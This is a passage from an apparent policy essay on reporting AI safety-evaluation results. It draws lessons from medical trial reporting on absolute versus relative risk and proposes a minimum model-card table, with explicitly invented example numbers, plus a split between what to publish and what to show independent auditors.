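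The best-known example of this problem is the British contraceptive pill scare of October 1995, when drug-safety officials warned that some newer pills roughly doubled the risk of blood clots compared with older ones. According to the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, the risk was about 1 in 7,000 women on the older pills and 2 in 7,000 on the newer ones, but the public heard mainly about the doubling. Many women stopped taking the pill, and an estimated 13,000 extra abortions followed in England and Wales the next year. Some of these women would probably have stopped even if they had known the absolute risk.

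*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which explains a widely used checklist for reporting medical trials, calls for both kinds of figure. Under item 26, researchers should give the result for each group and the size of the effect with its margin of error. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient died, they should give both the absolute and the relative effect.

*Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* quotes a good example from a trial of two types of stomach-acid drug. Of 13,415 patients in one group, 2,459 (18.3%) died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 2,333 of 13,356 (17.5%) in the other. The researchers estimated a risk ratio of 1.05 and a difference of 0.93 percentage points, with an interval for the difference from −0.01 to 1.88. Readers can see that death was common in both groups, the difference was small, and it could have been due to chance.

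Most researchers don't follow this advice. *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data* found that only 8% of the trials it reviewed gave both effects with confidence intervals. It also suggests an easier rule of giving the rate in each group and one of the two effects.

### What carries over to AI

The medical evidence applies most directly to relative claims, such as OpenAI's "roughly half as many flags" for GPT-6 Astra. Readers will probably find that more impressive than a fall of 0.07 percentage points.

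Google reports changes in percentage points, which are absolute differences. People in the medical studies found that format less persuasive, so those studies don't show that Google's figures exaggerate. In Google's format, the pill warning would have been "+0.014pp" and would have frightened very few people.

Google's format can make a large relative increase in a rare failure look trivial. Claude Mythos Preview's violation rate nearly tripled, but the increase would have looked trivial if Anthropic had published only the 1.4-point change.

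In medicine, absolute figures let doctors weigh a drug's benefits against its harms, because a trial can measure both in the same patients. Google's tables lack this advantage because Google measures violations and unjustified refusals on different prompts. Gemini 3 Pro's 10.4-point fall in text violations and 3.7-point rise in refusals therefore can't be combined into a net gain of 6.7 points.

The rule about giving each group's result applies fully to safety reports, with models in place of groups of patients. Google already publishes the absolute effect, so under the easier rule it would only need to add the two models' rates.

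### Standards for AI tests

Miller brought this kind of statistical reporting to language models in 2024, when he advised publishing both models' scores, the difference between them and the standard error of that difference.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a much longer checklist for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Their 28 items include:

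- the number of questions and an example with the model's answer
- the exact version of the model and the safeguards active during the test
- whether anyone compared the automated grader with human graders or other automated ones
- the uncertainty in the scores and the number of runs
- the results that would show the model has, or lacks, the dangerous ability
- how long staff had to interpret the results before release

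The fifth item would help most in cases where Google cleared Gemini models by comparing them with earlier ones. If Google had published in advance what score would count as a "material" gain, outsiders could have checked whether Gemini 3.6 Flash reached it. The sixth item would show whether a company had time to change its mind.

However, McCaslin and colleagues wrote their standard mainly for the results of one model. A developer with no human scores to compare with should give another point of comparison and explain it. An earlier model could be that comparison, but no checklist item specifically requires its score on the same test.

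Two government documents from 2026 deal more directly with comparisons. In January, the US standards agency NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance on automated tests of language models. Its intended readers include developers, business users and outside testers. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* that the draft recommends that testers make results comparable across models, report confidence intervals or standard errors, and avoid claims that go beyond what the test measured.

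The second document is *Best Practice* (2026), published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. It covers comparisons across models, versions and dates. Testers may sometimes give two models different prompts or settings, for example to find the most each can do, but they should always judge the answers with the same criteria and the same grader. They should also check an automated grader against human judgements on a representative sample.

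The network also recommends numbering each version of a test, as software companies do. The first number changes after a major redesign, the second after an addition or adjustment, and the third after a bug fix. Google could easily adopt this. If the card for Gemini 3.7 Flash had named version 4.1.0 of the text test and the card for 3.8 Flash had named 4.1.1, readers would know that Google had only fixed a bug in the test, not redesigned it.

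The document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science mainly covers tests of what a model can do. It excludes refusal tests and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and most people would put Google's content-safety tests in those categories. The network wrote the document for outside testers and left out how to interpret the results. Most of the advice would work just as well for Google's safety tables, but Google could ignore all of it without going against the document.

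Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urges NIST to recommend reporting the worst outcomes and how serious the failures were, because a badly formatted answer and a deleted database count equally in an average. The researchers also run each task five times, which shows whether a model fails on the same tasks each time. At the same failure rate, a model that consistently fails on the same few tasks is easier to fix than one that fails unpredictably.

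### A minimum table

A table short enough for any model card can combine these proposals. Cochrane's summary tables for medical reviews are a good example. According to *Communication of information on benefits and harms of multiple competing medical interventions*, their columns include the outcome, the comparative risks, the relative effect with its confidence interval, and the number of participants and studies.

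The table below does the same for one safety measure, written answers that promote violence or self-harm. All the numbers are invented.

| Entry | Result | What readers can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Rates on the same test | Old model 6.0%, new model 4.5% | The new model fails on about 1 prompt in 22, a quarter less often than the old one |
| Number of prompts | 4,000, with one answer from each model | The rates rest on 240 and 180 flagged answers |
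| Change and its 95% interval | −1.5 points (−2.1 to −0.9) | Chance is unlikely to explain the fall |
| Choice of prompts | Staff wrote difficult prompts before testing any of the models | The comparison isn't biased towards the old model's known weaknesses, but 4.5% is not a forecast for ordinary use |
| Grader error | Reviewers cleared 76 of the old model's flagged answers and 78 of the new model's. In 1,000 passed answers from each, they found 5 and 3 missed violations | Grading mistakes don't explain the fall |
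| Severity of confirmed violations | Old model: 152 mild, 12 serious. New model: 88 mild, 14 serious | The improvement is all in mild violations |
| Launch threshold | At most 15 serious violations, set before the test | The new model passed narrowly |
| Fixed reference model | 3.5% | The new model still does worse than an older model that the developer keeps for comparison |

In Google's current format, this result would appear as "−1.5pp". Readers would correctly conclude that the new model broke the policy less often on this test. They wouldn't learn that serious violations hadn't fallen, that two more would have kept the model from passing, or that the reference model had a lower violation rate.

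The interval assumes a paired comparison in which the grader flagged both models' answers on 130 prompts. A reader who had only the two rates would calculate a wider interval, from −2.5 to −0.5.

Developers are most likely to leave out the grader entry. After the review, the old model has 164 confirmed violations (4.1%) and the new one has 102 (about 2.6%), so the fall is still about 1.5 points. But the reviewers found that 43% of the new model's flagged answers were acceptable. If they had checked only the new model's answers, the developer could have compared the new model's 2.6% with the old model's unchecked 6.0% and claimed an improvement more than twice as large as the real one.

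The comparison with the reference model is weaker because the reviewers didn't check its answers. The developer could fix this by having them also check the reference model's 140 flagged answers.

One table can't cover everything. A developer would need a separate table for each kind of content and another for unjustified refusals.

### Objections

Companies could object that people will misquote rates from difficult prompts, and people probably will. A headline such as "AI promotes violence in 4.5% of answers" would be false for ordinary use. But people misquote changes too, as the OECD did with Google's 4.1-point rise.

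The best protection is to print an estimate for ordinary use beside the test result, preferably as a count, such as "about 3 in 10,000 conversations". Medical evidence gives some support for counts. Cochrane found that people understood them better than percentages for diagnostic and screening tests. *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction on Decisions* (Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues, 2009) suggests that counts are probably also the best way to present the effects of treatment.

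The minimum table doesn't reveal any test prompts. There is good reason to keep those secret, since developers might tune their models to a published test. NIST also has a programme to test models on data their developers haven't seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test* reports that the programme will begin with models that handle both images and text.

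Keeping a test secret from the public doesn't stop a developer from tuning its model to that test, though. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns testers that adjusting their methods using the same questions that produce the final score is one of the most common and consequential mistakes. Google already keeps some prompts hidden from its development teams, so it could use those for the published rates.

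Publishing both rates should add little cost, because a developer that reports a change has already tested both models. Testing a reference model too adds a little more. If each prompt and its answer use 2,000 tokens in total, and a million tokens cost $10, running the reference model on 4,000 prompts costs $80. Long simulated tasks can cost far more, but a developer could run the reference model on only some of them.

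Human review is the larger expense. To produce the invented table, people would have to read 420 flagged answers and 2,000 passed ones. At three minutes each, that takes about 121 hours, or three weeks for one person. Covering all six kinds of content in Google's policies would take about 18 weeks. A large developer can afford this for a major release. For a minor one, it could read fewer of the passed answers and publish a less precise estimate of how many violations the grader missed.

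The most serious objection is that journalists and customers will rank companies on figures that aren't comparable. A developer that writes very difficult prompts could report 4.5% while a less careful rival reports 2% on an easy test. The first developer would look worse because it had tested more thoroughly, and it would have a reason to make its next test easier, even if the report warned against comparing the figures.

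A shared reference model could make two companies' results easier to compare. Suppose both companies also ran the same freely downloadable model on their own tests, and it failed 30% of the time on the first company's test and 5% on the second's. Readers would see that the first test was much harder. They still couldn't rank the companies precisely, because the companies' policies differ and a model may be unusually weak on one company's prompts. To rank them, readers would need a test that an outside group runs on every company's models.

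### What to publish and what to show an auditor

A developer can publish every entry in the minimum table for everyday content without revealing a prompt. The material behind the entries is more sensitive, and some of it should go only to an independent auditor.

| Subject | Publish | Show only to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Number, topics, languages, how staff chose them, and a few that are no longer in use | The full set |
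| Answers | Violation rates and counts by severity | Every answer from both models |
| Grader | Its error rates for each model | Its instructions and its verdict on each answer |
| Test version | Version number and the share of prompts replaced since the last release | The old and new prompts side by side |
| Launch threshold | The value, and the date when the developer set it | Details of weapons tests that could help an attacker |

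The grader's instructions belong in the last column because a developer may use a program similar to the grader to block harmful answers in its products, and attackers could study the instructions for gaps. Princeton University researchers want testers to release full transcripts. They used transcripts to find that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations in a customer-service test. Releasing transcripts is a good idea for subjects like refunds, but those on dangerous subjects such as nerve gas should go to an auditor instead.

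McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and print a statement from that body in its report. For a comparison between two models, the statement should confirm that both received the same prompts, that the same grader marked their responses, and that the published counts match the records.

Readers also need to know how much the auditor could see. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that reports on AI tests identify the auditor and describe the scope and methods of the audit. An auditor who reran the grader on all 8,000 answers has checked much more than one who read only the developer's summary, even if both sign the same statement.
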